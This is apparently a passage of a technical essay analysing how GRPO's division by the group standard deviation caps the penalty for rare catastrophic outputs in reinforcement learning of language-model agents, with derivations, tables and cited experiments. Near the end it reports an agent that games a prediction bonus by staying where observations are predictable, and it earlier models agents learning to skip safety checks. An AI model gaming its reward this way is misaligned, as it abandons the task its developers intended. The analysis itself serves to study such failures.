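Their remedy, History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting (HA-DW), multiplies each advantage by a weight. The algorithm keeps a running estimate C of the model's average success rate across batches and treats a prompt as easy if its group mean is above C and hard if it is below. The weight is

λ · exp(±|p̂ − C|),

where λ is a constant. The sign is positive for failures on easy prompts and successes on hard ones, which increases their influence, and negative for the other two cases.

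The correction is approximate. Suppose C is 0.5 and one answer in a group of eight fails. With λ = 1.3, one of the best settings in the experiments, the failure's weight is 1.3 · exp(0.375) = 1.89. This weight changes its centred advantage from −0.875 to −1.66, well past the true value of about −1.

Yang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models and one Llama model on mathematics problems and tested them on mathematics and code. Adding HA-DW to GRPO raised the average mathematics score from 46.5 to 48.7 on the four-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 49.6 to 52.5 on the eight-billion-parameter one. Their code scores rose by 2.6 and 2.4 points. Over five runs of the smaller Qwen model, the gain was statistically significant on all five mathematics benchmarks. Most combinations also improved on a smaller set of tests that included instruction following and tool use.

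None of the tests measured safety, and most of the gain came from hard prompts. Applying the weights only to hard prompts raised the smaller model's average to 48.2. Also reweighting easy prompts, where rare failures occur, added only half a point. HA-DW adds no learning signal to groups that have none, so it cannot help when the model never samples the failure.

A developer also cannot apply the formula unchanged to a penalty of −100. In the group with six good answers, one poor answer and one catastrophe, the mean is −11.75. If C is 0.7, the method classifies the prompt as very hard. The catastrophe's weight, before multiplication by λ, is exp(−12.45), or about four millionths, which nearly eliminates its penalty. The other seven rollouts, including the poor one, each get a weight of about 255,000.

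## How the group standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty

In the group with six good answers, one poor answer and one catastrophe, subtracting the group mean gives the catastrophe an advantage of −88.25. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, 33.4, and the advantage becomes −2.65. If the developer raises the penalty D from 100 to 1,000, the catastrophe's distance from the mean and the standard deviation both grow by a factor of 9.9, so the advantage is still −2.65.

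### Why the penalty cancels

The algebra is simplest when the other rewards are equal. Suppose G − 1 rollouts earn the same reward r and one catastrophe earns −D. The gap between them is Δ = r + D, and the group mean is r − Δ/G. Each ordinary rollout is Δ/G above the mean, and the catastrophe is Δ(G − 1)/G below it. The variance is the average of the squared deviations:

[(G − 1)(Δ/G)² + (Δ(G − 1)/G)²] / G = Δ²(G − 1)/G².

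The standard deviation is therefore Δ√(G − 1)/G. Dividing each deviation by it removes Δ:

- advantage of the catastrophe = −√(G − 1)
- advantage of each other rollout = +1/√(G − 1)

The table shows the result for seven good answers and one catastrophe.

| Penalty D | Standard deviation | Catastrophe, mean-only | Catastrophe, GRPO | Each good answer, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | −1.75 | −2.65 | +0.38 |
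| 10 | 3.64 | −9.63 | −2.65 | +0.38 |
| 100 | 33.4 | −88.4 | −2.65 | +0.38 |
| 1,000 | 331 | −876 | −2.65 | +0.38 |

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, derived the same advantages for answers graded right or wrong and noted that rescaling the rewards leaves the advantages unchanged. Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, proved a version of this result for agents that sometimes cause harm while carrying out harmless requests. If a developer multiplies the penalties in a group by c, the advantages approach a fixed limit as c grows. When only one of the G outputs in a group is a violation, the limit for that output is −√(G − 1).

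In a group of two, even the group's composition no longer affects the advantages. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that the better answer always gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, whatever the difference between their rewards.

### Samuelson's inequality

The other rewards do not have to be equal for the limit to hold. In any set of n numbers, no number can be more than √(n − 1) standard deviations from the mean. The economist Paul Samuelson published this inequality in 1968, and the mathematician Edmond Laguerre had established it in a different context in 1880. Sharma (2017), in *Remark On Variance Bounds*, gives a short proof. Separate one number x from the rest, and let v be the variance of the remaining n − 1 numbers. The variance of the whole set is then

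std² = ((n − 1)/n) · v + (x − mean)²/(n − 1).

Since v cannot be negative, (x − mean)² is at most (n − 1) · std², which proves the inequality. The bound is exact only when v is zero, which happens when the other numbers are all equal. Variation among the ordinary answers therefore makes a catastrophe's advantage slightly weaker than −√(G − 1). As D grows, v becomes negligible next to std², so the advantage approaches the bound.

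If the standard deviation is computed by dividing by G − 1 instead of G, the bound is (G − 1)/√G, which is 2.47 for a group of eight. In Grubbs' test for outliers, as described by the US standards agency NIST, the threshold is this bound multiplied by a number below 1, so an extreme value can still exceed it. A fixed rule that flags values more than three standard deviations from the mean would never flag anything in a group of eight.

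Larger groups raise the bound slowly. It is 3.87 for 16 rollouts and 7.94 for 64, using G in the standard deviation.

If a group contains several catastrophes, each one gets a less negative advantage. Sharma also proves an extension by Mallows and Richter, which limits how far the average of any k numbers in a set can be from the mean of the whole set. For k equally bad catastrophes among otherwise equal rewards, the advantage of each is −√((G − k)/k). In a group of eight, that is −1.73 for two catastrophes and −1 for four. At q = 1/1000, nearly every catastrophe is alone in its group, so its advantage is close to the maximum magnitude.

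### Trivial faults in uniform groups

Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small penalties. If seven answers score 1 and the eighth scores 0.99 because of a misplaced comma, GRPO gives the eighth an advantage of −2.65, the same as it would if the agent had deleted the user's files.

The same fault can get a positive advantage in a different group. If one of the seven other answers scores 0, the answer with the misplaced comma gets an advantage of +0.35. Its advantage depends almost entirely on the other answers the model wrote for that prompt.

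Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *TAR*, proved a general version of this result, which they call penalty-scale cancellation. In their setting every answer in a group earns the same base reward, and the developer subtracts a penalty βzᵢ, where zᵢ measures the fault in answer i and β is an adjustable weight. GRPO's advantage is then

Aᵢ = −(zᵢ − mean(z)) / (std(z) + ε/β),

where ε is the tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Reducing β has almost no effect until β · std(z) is about as small as ε. If ε is one millionth, a lone fault in a group of eight would have to cost only about three millionths of a point before its advantage fell by half.

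Xu and colleagues study agents that answer questions about images and can search the web. An earlier method, MMSearch-R1, deducts 0.1 from the reward for a correct answer if the agent searched. In their tests on a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, the agent trained with ordinary GRPO searched on 95.5% of questions and answered 55.2% correctly, while the one trained with MMSearch-R1 searched on 45.3% and answered 53.7% correctly. Xu and colleagues attribute the strong effect of small penalties to the cancellation. This comparison alone does not isolate the effect of dividing by the standard deviation, because a deduction of 0.1 would also discourage searching in a method that only subtracts the group mean.

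*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) compares two rewards for lists of items recommended by a language model. One is 0 or 1, and the other is the share of people who named the recommended item. With the second reward, a recommendation that matches one person out of 40 can get the same advantage as one that matches all 40. One training run with this reward diverged after about 850 steps, when a measure of the model's drift from its starting point rose from 0.6 to 47. Another model trained normally once the method controlled for length, so the paper treats this amplification of small rewards as a worst case.

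Dividing by the standard deviation has much less effect when rewards are 0 or 1. In a group of eight that contains both rewards, the standard deviation is always between 0.33 and 0.5, so the divisor varies by a factor of at most 1.51. Losing information about severity cannot matter on such problems, because every wrong answer receives the same reward.

### What happens to the other answers

A catastrophe also changes how well good answers can be distinguished from poor ones in its group. The table below starts with four good and four poor answers, then replaces one poor answer with a catastrophe.

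| Group of eight | Each good answer | Each poor answer | Catastrophe | Gap between good and poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four good, four poor | +1.00 | −1.00 | none present | 2.00 |
| Four good, three poor, D = 1 | +0.90 | −0.54 | −1.98 | 1.44 |
| Four good, three poor, D = 10 | +0.50 | +0.21 | −2.62 | 0.28 |
| Four good, three poor, D = 100 | +0.39 | +0.36 | −2.65 | 0.030 |
| Four good, three poor, D = 1,000 | +0.38 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.003 |

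A good answer and a poor one differ by one point of reward, so their advantages differ by 1/std. For large D the standard deviation is about D√(G − 1)/G, which makes the gap about 3/D in a group of eight. Dong and colleagues note that the gap shrinks as D grows, but the better answer always keeps the higher advantage.

The squared advantages in any group add up to G, because dividing by the standard deviation sets their average to 1. In a group of eight with D = 100, the catastrophe's squared advantage is almost exactly 7. The other seven answers split the remaining 1 almost equally, whether they are good or poor.

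This compression is a minor loss for a single rare catastrophe, because it affects only one group in 125 in the running example. Dividing by the standard deviation also limits the damage from the shifted mean, by cutting a poor answer's advantage in such a group from about +12 to +0.36.

The compression does matter when large penalties are common, because many groups then lose most of their information about quality. A moderate penalty avoids much of this loss. In the table, D = 10 gives the catastrophe 99% of the largest possible advantage and leaves a gap between good and poor answers nine times as wide as D = 100 does.

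### The effective penalty

How strongly training discourages catastrophes depends on how the few groups that contain one compare with the many that do not. This comparison gives an effective penalty, which is the raw penalty that would have the same average influence without division by the standard deviation.

Suppose ordinary groups have a standard deviation of about s. GRPO divides their advantages by s, so these groups have the same effect as they would in a mean-only method with a learning rate 1/s times as large. Now suppose that method also meets a lone catastrophe, scored Δ below the average of the other answers. Its advantage is −Δ(G − 1)/G, and the larger learning rate turns this into −Δ(G − 1)/(Gs). GRPO gives the same catastrophe about −√(G − 1), provided D is large. The two are equal when

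Δ = s · G/√(G − 1).

For s = 0.5 and G = 8, the effective gap is 1.5. A penalty of 100, 1,000 or a million therefore has the same average effect as scoring the catastrophe 1.5 points below the mean of the other answers. If half of those answers score 1 and half score 0, the catastrophe counts as a reward of about −1.

In the running example, the model answers well 80% of the time, so s is about 0.4 and the effective gap is about 1.2. The other answers average 0.8, so training treats the catastrophe as if its reward were about −0.4 instead of −100. Replacing every catastrophe with a poor answer then counts only as much as turning a poor answer into a good one in fewer than one in two thousand rollouts. Under the raw rewards, it would count as much as doing so in one in ten.

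The derivation rests on several assumptions:

- No group contains more than one catastrophe, which is nearly always true when Gq is far below 1.
- D is much larger than the spread of the ordinary rewards.
- The update is the first after sampling, so GRPO's clip has no effect.
- Ordinary groups have similar standard deviations.

The last assumption is the least realistic, because a group with seven good answers has a smaller standard deviation than one with four. Averaging over all possible mixtures of good and poor answers in the running example gives an effective gap of 1.26, close to the simple estimate. The average would match the estimate less closely if the prompts varied widely in difficulty. Dividing by G − 1 instead of G when computing the standard deviation makes no difference here.

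The formula also has no meaning if the ordinary rewards never vary, because s is then zero. Groups without a catastrophe give no training signal, so the prompt's only signal comes from groups that contain one. GRPO still assigns the catastrophic output an advantage of −2.65.

Larger groups increase the effective gap, but only in proportion to the square root of their size. With s = 0.5, a group of 64 raises it from 1.5 to 4.

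### How training can discourage caution

An effective penalty this small can reverse the direction of training. Suppose an agent can check for a backup before it changes any files. A successful attempt earns a reward of 1, minus 0.05 if the agent checks, because checking takes an extra step. With the check, every attempt succeeds. Without it, one attempt in a thousand destroys the user's files and earns −100. The average reward is 0.95 with the check and 0.899 without it, so a method that maximizes average reward should learn to check.

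Suppose the agent checks in half of its rollouts, and GRPO trains it in groups of eight. About 99.6% of the groups contain no catastrophe. Rewards in these groups differ only by the 0.05, and dividing by the group standard deviation makes that difference as large as the one between a right and a wrong answer. The average push on the log-odds of skipping the check is +0.464 per group. In the other 0.4% of groups, the catastrophe gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other rollouts get about +0.38 whether they checked or not, so the average push is −0.165. Weighted by how often each kind of group occurs, the push towards skipping the check is 0.46 and the push against it is 0.0007.

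GRPO would therefore train this agent to skip the check, although checking has the higher average reward. Increasing D would not change the result, because the catastrophe already has the most negative advantage that the group size allows. A mean-only method would push towards checking on average, since its expected update follows the true gradient.

The result is less extreme if rewards also vary for unrelated reasons. With s = 0.4 and an effective gap of 1.2, GRPO reinforces a precaution only if it reduces reward by less than about 0.0012 per rollout. With the raw rewards, the limit would be 0.1.

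Dong and colleagues describe the same process in agents that can either act directly or check first. The penalty does not affect groups in which nothing goes wrong, and these groups continue to train the agent to check less often. When the researchers multiplied every negative reward by 4 or 8, most episodes with a hidden hazard still ended in harm.

### The group-standard-deviation identity

Bay and Yearick give an exact account of what remains after the division when each answer is either right or wrong. Suppose k of the G answers are right. Let s₊ be the average of ∇ log π over the right answers and s₋ the average over the wrong ones. Subtracting the group mean gives each right answer an advantage of 1 − k/G and each wrong one −k/G. Averaged over the group, the update is

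(k/G)(1 − k/G) · (s₊ − s₋) = σ² · (s₊ − s₋),

where σ = √(k(G − k))/G is the group's standard deviation. Dividing by σ leaves

g = σ · (s₊ − s₋).

They call this the group-standard-deviation identity. The difference s₊ − s₋ is the direction from wrong answers towards right ones, and σ scales the step. The undivided update contains a factor of σ², so one factor of σ remains after GRPO divides by σ.

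The identity extends to a penalty of any size. If the two possible rewards differ by Δ, the undivided update and the standard deviation are both Δ times as large. Δ therefore cancels, and the size of the step depends only on how many answers receive each reward. For one catastrophe among eight rollouts, σ is 0.33, whatever the penalty.

### The arcsine objective

Let p be the probability of a right answer. As groups grow, the average of σ approaches √(p(1 − p)). This is the slope, with respect to the log-odds of a right answer, of the function

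2 arcsin √p.

Changing the log-odds by a small amount changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, and the derivative of 2 arcsin √p with respect to p is 1/√(p(1 − p)). The slope of 2 arcsin √p with respect to the log-odds is the product of these, √(p(1 − p)). With large groups and right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO therefore maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p over prompts, whereas a mean-only method maximises the average of p. Bay and Yearick credit this large-group limit to earlier work by Christos Thrampoulidis and colleagues.

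If the grader scores only safety, p is 1 − q, and for small q the objective is approximately π − 2√q, where π is the number 3.14, so it does not depend on the penalty D. Reducing q from 1/1000 to zero would raise the objective by 0.063, or 2% of its maximum, while raising the share of safe answers by only 0.1 percentage points. Dividing by the group standard deviation therefore gives rare failures more weight than their frequency alone would, but it removes any distinction between mild and severe ones.

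Small groups deliver little of this extra weight. With perfect knowledge of the reward distribution, the standardised value of a failure at q = 1/1000 would be

−√((1 − q)/q) = −√999 ≈ −31.6.

The largest penalty a group of eight can give is −2.65, about a twelfth of the −31.6 that a lone failure would get in a group of 1,000. The average update over all groups is also about a twelfth of its large-group limit, at roughly 0.0026 per group compared with 0.0316. By Bay and Yearick's approximate formula, a prompt with q = 1/1000 needs groups of at least 2,500 rollouts to come within 5% of the limit. They note that the formula underestimates the group size needed for such lopsided prompts.

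They found the same shortfall on mathematics problems, where they measured the share of the total gradient that goes to prompts the model solves less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. Dividing by the group standard deviation raised that share from 13.9% to 24.7% in the large-group limit, but only from 14.3% to 17.0% in a simulated training run with groups of eight.

Very large groups would also make the size of the penalty matter again within a prompt. Vojnovic and Yun show that, for any rewards, GRPO's objective on a prompt approaches the gain in expected reward divided by the standard deviation of the reward under the old policy as groups grow. Each group then contains catastrophes at close to their true rate, so the same divisor applies to everything the model writes for that prompt. The difference between a good answer and a catastrophe again counts 101 times as much as the difference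 between a good answer and a poor one.

The drawback is slower learning about everything else on that prompt. In the running example, the divisor would be 3.2, compared with 0.4 if catastrophes never happened, so updates that improve answer quality would be one-eighth the size. With D = 1,000, they would be about one-eightieth the size. The catastrophe's advantage would still go no lower than −31.6, which limits its weight relative to other prompts.

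For right-or-wrong rewards, dividing by the standard deviation does not change the ideal result, since the objective is highest when the model solves every prompt, with or without the division. This may not hold for other rewards. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies rewards that depend on the other answers in the group, such as a bonus for variety. With these rewards, the division changed the policy that training settles on by up to 0.19, and trained nine-billion-parameter models ended within 0.01 of the calculated values. These rewards differ from a fixed penalty for harm, but the experiment shows that the division can affect where training ends as well as how fast it gets there.

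### A navigation model and its most dangerous prompts

Developers of a robot-navigation model had to deal with a safety penalty that could outweigh the rest of the reward. In the system described in *ABot-N1* (2026), a four-billion-parameter model uses camera images to mark the point the robot should head for. The developers trained it with GRPO on a weighted sum of three scores: whether the output had the right format, how close the chosen point was to the correct one, and how far it was from obstacles and forbidden areas such as vehicle lanes.

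The safety score is constant as long as the point keeps a safe distance. Inside that margin the penalty grows exponentially, as

exp(β(d_safe − d)),

where d is the distance to the nearest forbidden area, d_safe is the edge of the margin and β sets the steepness. If the rollouts in a group differ slightly in d, their safety scores differ by that amount times the slope of the curve. The slope also grows exponentially, and the variance grows with its square. Moving far enough into the margin to double the slope therefore quadruples the variance.

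GRPO divides the sum of the three scores by a single standard deviation. When the safety score dominates that standard deviation, differences in how well the rollouts reach the target shrink. A catastrophic output shrinks the gap between good and poor answers in the same way. *ABot-N1* describes the risk that exploding variance will mask the gradient for reaching the target. Standardising each score separately would be another way to address this.

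The developers set a minimum share of the variance that had to come from the target score. From this they derived a lower limit on the average distance to forbidden areas, and they discarded every prompt on which the model's rollouts fell below it. They sampled the remaining prompts from safe, critical and dangerous situations in a ratio of 5:3:2, which left about half a million training episodes. They kept the dangerous fifth because its steep penalty pushes the model away from forbidden areas most strongly. They also clamped the worst outcomes, such as a point deep inside a forbidden area, to a large negative floor so that these outcomes would always get the lowest advantage in their group.

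The filter protects the task signal by removing the prompts on which the model's choices were, on average, the most dangerous. The model also had the most to learn about safety from those prompts, and the floor alone cannot make up for losing them because it affects only the prompts that remain.

In this case, unlike in a rare catastrophe, the whole group is close to danger, so the average distance reveals the problem before training begins. When 999 in 1,000 rollouts on a prompt are harmless, a filter based on the group's average would almost always classify the situation as safe.

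## What changes when the division is dropped or taken over a larger sample

With a mean-only method, the catastrophe in the group with six good answers and one poor one keeps its advantage of −88.25. The size of the penalty the developer chose therefore affects the update again, and the average update follows the gradient of the expected reward, but individual updates become much noisier.

### The variance grows with the square of the penalty

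In a mean-only method, the squared advantages in a group add up on average to (G − 1) times the variance of a single reward. That variance is about

s² + qΔ²,

where s is the standard deviation of the ordinary rewards and Δ is the gap between their average and the catastrophe's reward. In the running example s² is 0.16, while qΔ² is about 10 at D = 100 and about 1,000 at D = 1,000. A tenfold larger penalty makes the average push against catastrophes ten times as strong and adds a hundred times as much variance.

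A larger penalty doesn't make that push more reliable. One rollout contributes about qD to it on average, with a standard deviation of about √q · D, so D cancels out of their ratio. But the larger penalty also adds variance, which harms the learning of answer quality because it affects the other seven rollouts through the shifted mean.

Most of the variance comes from a few steps. In a batch of 128 groups of eight (1,024 rollouts) with one catastrophe, the squared advantages add up to about 8,900 in the catastrophe's group and about 142 in the other 127 groups combined, so one prompt accounts for 98% of the total. If the gradients of individual rollouts are similar in length and point in unrelated directions, the step is about eight times as long as it would be without the catastrophe.

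### Gradient clipping puts a limit back

Training code usually guards against such steps by clipping the gradient norm. It averages the gradient over the batch and, if the result is longer than a threshold c, scales the whole gradient down to length c. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026), which trains an image generator to avoid unsafe pictures, uses a threshold of 1.0.

Suppose c equals the length of an ordinary step. In the batch above, clipping shrinks the whole gradient to about an eighth of its length. The catastrophe's group takes up nearly all of the permitted step, and the other 127 groups contribute about an eighth of what they normally would. Raising D to 1,000 hardly changes the catastrophe's share, which was already near the maximum, but cuts the other groups' contribution to about 1/78 of normal.

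The limit corresponds to an effective gap, in the sense used for GRPO earlier. A lone catastrophe adds a vector of length Δ√((G − 1)/G) to the batch's summed gradient, if each rollout's gradient has length 1. An ordinary batch of n rollouts has a summed gradient of length s√(n(G − 1)/G). The two are equal when

Δ = s√n.

With s = 0.4 and n = 1,024, the effective gap is 12.8. The clipped update is therefore the same as if the catastrophe had scored about 13 points below the other answers, however large D is. GRPO's effective gap was 1.2, so dropping the division still helps, but most of the 100-point penalty is lost.

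Checking for a backup lowers the agent's reward by 0.05 and prevents a catastrophe once in a thousand attempts. With an effective gap of 12.8, training favours such a precaution only if it lowers reward by less than about 0.013, so the agent would still learn to skip the check. With a threshold four times as high, it would learn to check. These figures assume that most batches contain no catastrophe. If nearly every batch contains one, clipping shrinks every batch's contribution by a similar factor and distorts the balance less.

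Gradient clipping involves the same trade-off. *Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (2023) proves that clipping noisy gradients introduces a bias that no choice of step size removes. Raising the clipping threshold reduces this bias, but *Bias-Variance Trade-off for Clipped Stochastic First-Order Methods* (2025) shows that it also increases the variance.

### How Adam rescales a rare gradient

Most developers do not apply the gradient directly. They pass it to Adam, an optimiser that Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, designed to choose a separate step size for each parameter. Adam keeps a running average m of the parameter's gradient g and another, v, of its square. With the default settings, each step computes

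m ← 0.9m + 0.1g and v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²,

and then moves the parameter by the learning rate times m/√v. Multiplying every gradient by the same constant changes m and √v equally, so it has no effect on the step.

Suppose a parameter has received no gradient until a catastrophe produces one, g, late in training. Then m is 0.1g and √v is about 0.032 times the size of g, so the first step is about 3.16 times the learning rate, however large g is. Kingma and Ba give this as the largest step Adam can take, reached in exactly this case of extreme sparsity. m then takes dozens of steps to fade, and over that time the parameter moves by a total of about 32 times the learning rate, again regardless of D. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) describes this drift between rare gradients and proves that it stays bounded.

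Parameters that also receive ordinary gradients behave less simply. If a catastrophe makes a parameter's gradient K times its usual size, its contribution to the next step is about

0.1K / √(1 + 0.001K²)

times the learning rate. In the batch of 1,024, K is about 8 for D = 100, which gives 0.78. For D = 1,000, K is about 78 and the result is 2.9, so a tenfold penalty produces a step less than four times as large. The larger penalty also raises √v by a factor of about 2.7. Adam then takes smaller steps on everything else the parameter has to learn, and v needs well over a thousand steps to recover.

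Training code normally clips the gradient before passing it to Adam, so Adam never receives the large value. This avoids the later slowdown but also removes most of the effect the developer wanted from the larger penalty.

### What the PPO clip limits

GRPO also has the clip that it inherited from PPO. Let ρ be the probability of a token under the current model divided by its probability when the model sampled it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, defined the objective for that token as

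min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where A is the advantage and ε is typically 0.2. On the first update after sampling ρ is 1, so an advantage of −88 has its full effect.

If the code reuses the batch for further updates, the clip removes the gradient of a token with a negative advantage once the token's probability has fallen by more than 20%. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the objective then gains nothing from lowering the probability further, but does not bring it back if one large step has already overshot. Other tokens' gradients can also keep moving it. In simulated-robot experiments with ε = 0.1, *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) measured new-to-old probability ratios from about 0.007 to 4.5, despite a clip range of 0.9 to 1.1. Even if every token stopped at a ratio of 0.8, ten such tokens would together cut a rollout's probability by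 89%.

Clipping sets no limit on the gradient of a token in the catastrophic rollout that has become more likely since sampling. That gradient carries a factor of ρA, whose size grows with ρ. *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (Liu and Chen, 2026) treats this as a flaw, because a few such tokens can dominate an update and suppress useful reasoning steps in a failed solution. Its method also removes the gradient when ρ exceeds 1.2, and it raised the average accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on three sets of competition problems from 17.5% to 20.7%. For a catastrophic output the change could be harmful, because a token that leads to file deletion and is becoming more likely would get no correction until the next round of sampling. The method's bound on the remaining gradient is proportional to the largest advantage, so in a mean-only method it still grows with D.

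### Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch

A compromise is to subtract each group's own mean but divide by the standard deviation of all the rewards in the batch. The table compares the rules for a batch of 1,024 rollouts. Half the answers are good and half are poor, except that one group has four good answers, three poor ones and a catastrophe.

| Rule | Penalty D | Catastrophe | Poor answer in its group | Gap between good and poor in other groups |
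|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-only | 100 | −88 | +12 | 1.00 |
| Mean-only | 1,000 | −876 | +125 | 1.00 |
| Group standard deviation | 100 | −2.65 | +0.36 | 2.00 |
| Group standard deviation | 1,000 | −2.65 | +0.38 | 2.00 |
| Batch standard deviation | 100 | −27.7 | +3.8 | 0.31 |
| Batch standard deviation | 1,000 | −28.0 | +4.0 | 0.03 |

The limit of √(n − 1) standard deviations still applies, but n is now 1,024, so the limit is about 32. Subtracting the group mean instead of the batch mean lowers it to 28. The catastrophe gets more than ten times the advantage that GRPO gives it, and increasing D again has little effect once D is large.

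When the standard deviation is taken over the whole batch, one catastrophe shrinks the gap between good and poor answers to every other prompt. Without the catastrophe, the standard deviation would be 0.5 and good answers would be 2 points above poor ones. The catastrophe raises the standard deviation to 3.2, which reduces the gap to 0.31. In GRPO, the gap shrinks only in the catastrophe's own group. The catastrophe's effect on the mean also causes more distortion than in GRPO. Poor answers in the same group as the catastrophe get +3.8, while a good answer in an evenly split group elsewhere gets only +0.16.

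The effective gap is again s√n, as with gradient clipping when the threshold is set at the ordinary gradient length, because both operations divide the whole batch by a number determined mostly by the catastrophic output.

*TRiMS* (2026), a method for shortening a model's reasoning, uses batch scaling to reduce the advantages in groups with one correct answer and the rest wrong. GRPO amplifies these advantages because such a group has a small standard deviation, and dividing by the batch's larger one shrinks them. Batch scaling has the opposite effect on a group with a large penalty, whose standard deviation is 33, compared with 3.2 for the batch. Switching to the batch divisor multiplies the sum of that group's squared advantages by about 110.

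### Running averages of the scale

A developer could instead divide by a running average of the scale, computed only from earlier batches. Because this divisor is fixed before the model writes its answers, it works like a change in the learning rate and does not change the direction of the expected update. After a period without catastrophes, the divisor would be about 0.4, so the next catastrophe would get an advantage of around −220. The penalty keeps its full relative size and all of its variance, so the developer still needs protection against a huge step.

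A catastrophe also affects later batches when rewards are scaled by a running standard deviation. If each batch contributes 1% to the running variance, a penalty of 100 raises the standard deviation from 0.40 to 0.51. A penalty of 1,000 raises it to about 3.2, which slows all learning for hundreds of batches. If catastrophes occur in most batches, the running value settles near the true standard deviation of the rewards, and the method becomes mean-only training with a lower learning rate.

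Dividing by a separate average for each prompt has a worse side effect. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) keeps such an average for every training prompt, giving each new visit a weight of 10%, but uses it to decide which prompts to sample. If a developer divided by it instead, a single catastrophe would raise the average from 0.4 to about 3.7, and on the next visit the prompt now known to be dangerous would have about a ninth of its former influence.

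### The case for keeping the division

Ge and colleagues use their experiments to support a theoretical argument for dividing by each prompt's standard deviation. The argument starts from curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move. Where curvature is high, the gradient is accurate only over a short distance, so the standard advice is to make the step size inversely proportional to the curvature.

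For a prompt that the model solves with probability p, they prove that the curvature is at most a constant times the reward variance, p(1 − p). A step must also be safe at the nearby points it passes through, where their bound on the curvature is a constant times the standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)). Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives each prompt a suitable step size. They show that this improves the guaranteed speed of convergence whenever the standard deviation, averaged over prompts and training steps, is below 0.4, as it was in their runs on GSM8K.

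The proof assumes right-or-wrong rewards, a single correct answer per prompt, exact gradients and a log-linear model, in which fixed features determine the logits. It also assumes that learning one prompt does not affect another. Ge and colleagues found that this last assumption nearly holds at the start of training but holds less well later.

The experiments used eight rollouts per prompt and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table shows final accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs, at the learning rate that worked best for the mean-only method.

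| Rule | GSM8K, easy | GSM8K, hard | MATH, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group standard deviation | 97.2 | 87.1 | 58.3 |
| Batch standard deviation | 96.1 | 85.3 | 55.7 |
| Mean-only | 95.1 | 84.2 | 54.1 |

The advantage appeared after about 100 steps, when prompts began to differ in difficulty. With a seven-billion-parameter model that could already solve 68% of its training problems, the final scores under the three rules were within a point of one another.

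The curvature argument extends to large penalties. If one output earns −D and all others earn the same reward, the curvature bound grows in proportion to Δ, so the prompt needs a shorter step. But the step should depend on the prompt's true standard deviation, which is 3.2 in the running example. The standard deviation measured in a group of eight is about 0.4 when the group contains no catastrophe and about 33 when it contains one. The resulting step is about eight times too long in 124 groups out of 125 and ten times too short in the group that contains the catastrophe. The curvature argument therefore supports using a stable scale for each prompt, but GRPO's divisor estimates that scale poorly when penalties are rare and large.

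### Experiments with other scales

Ge and colleagues did not test large penalties, and the other experiments that compare scaling rules don't cover penalties that are both rare and large.

In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the broadest comparison. They trained Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters on mathematics, using batches of 1,024 rollouts. With rewards of 0 and 1, standardising within each group gave steadier training and higher final accuracy than standardising over the batch or not at all. Training with batch standardisation sometimes collapsed, which they attribute to a few outliers dominating an unbalanced batch. With rewards of −1 and 1, batch standardisation worked well.

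The formula cannot explain that recovery. Replacing every reward r with 2r − 1 doubles both its distance from the mean and the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. The difference probably came from another part of the training setup or from variation between runs. The recovery is therefore weak evidence about the effect of reward size, especially for a penalty of 100, because the rewards spanned only two points.

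Liu, Liu and colleagues also found that removing the standard deviation made training more stable on easy problems, where nearly all rewards were equal, and made little difference on hard ones. They recommend combining the group's mean with the batch's standard deviation, which did better than GRPO's rule at both model sizes. This result contradicts the GSM8K table above. But with right-or-wrong rewards and groups of eight, GRPO's divisor varies by a factor of at most 1.5, so neither experiment provides much evidence about a divisor that jumps from 0.4 to 33.

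The case for dropping division by the standard deviation is stronger when rewards have finer gradations. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that this division amplifies the noise in a prompt's gradient most when the prompt's rewards hardly vary. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that, in practice, removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of answers when the reward model was noisy, but had little effect when rewards were sparse and noise-free.

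*GRPO's Main Flaw* (Cesista, 2025), a blog post, discusses large rewards for agents that earn rewards from several tasks in one rollout. A total of −5 means that the agent failed consistently, which is more informative than a total of −1, but the division can cancel the difference. Cesista reports that GRPO did slightly worse in such environments than methods without the division, but gives no figures. The reasoning applies directly to a severe harm, although Cesista's large rewards are common enough to appear several times in a group of seven.

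The work on unsafe images is closer in subject. *SafeDiffusion-R1* defends the division by arguing that unsafe prompts would otherwise dominate the gradient and cause over-correction. A variant that used only a negative reward for nudity produced the fewest unsafe images, but its image quality collapsed. The harm in these experiments was frequent, so they show the danger of a dominant penalty but give little evidence about a penalty that is rarely triggered in training.

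The clearest evidence that the division itself can ruin training comes from *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026), which trained agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Success earned 10 points and failure 0, and the agent could gain up to about 0.1 for correctly predicting what it would observe next. When all four episodes in a group failed, the prediction rewards were almost the only difference between them, and GRPO's division scaled that difference up to about the size of one between success and failure. The agent learned to stay where everything was predictable, and its success rate fell to 1.0%, compared with 49.5% without the prediction reward and 51.6% with the prediction reward but without the division. A later test on 140 games gave similar results, with 0.7% success with the division and 52.9% without it.

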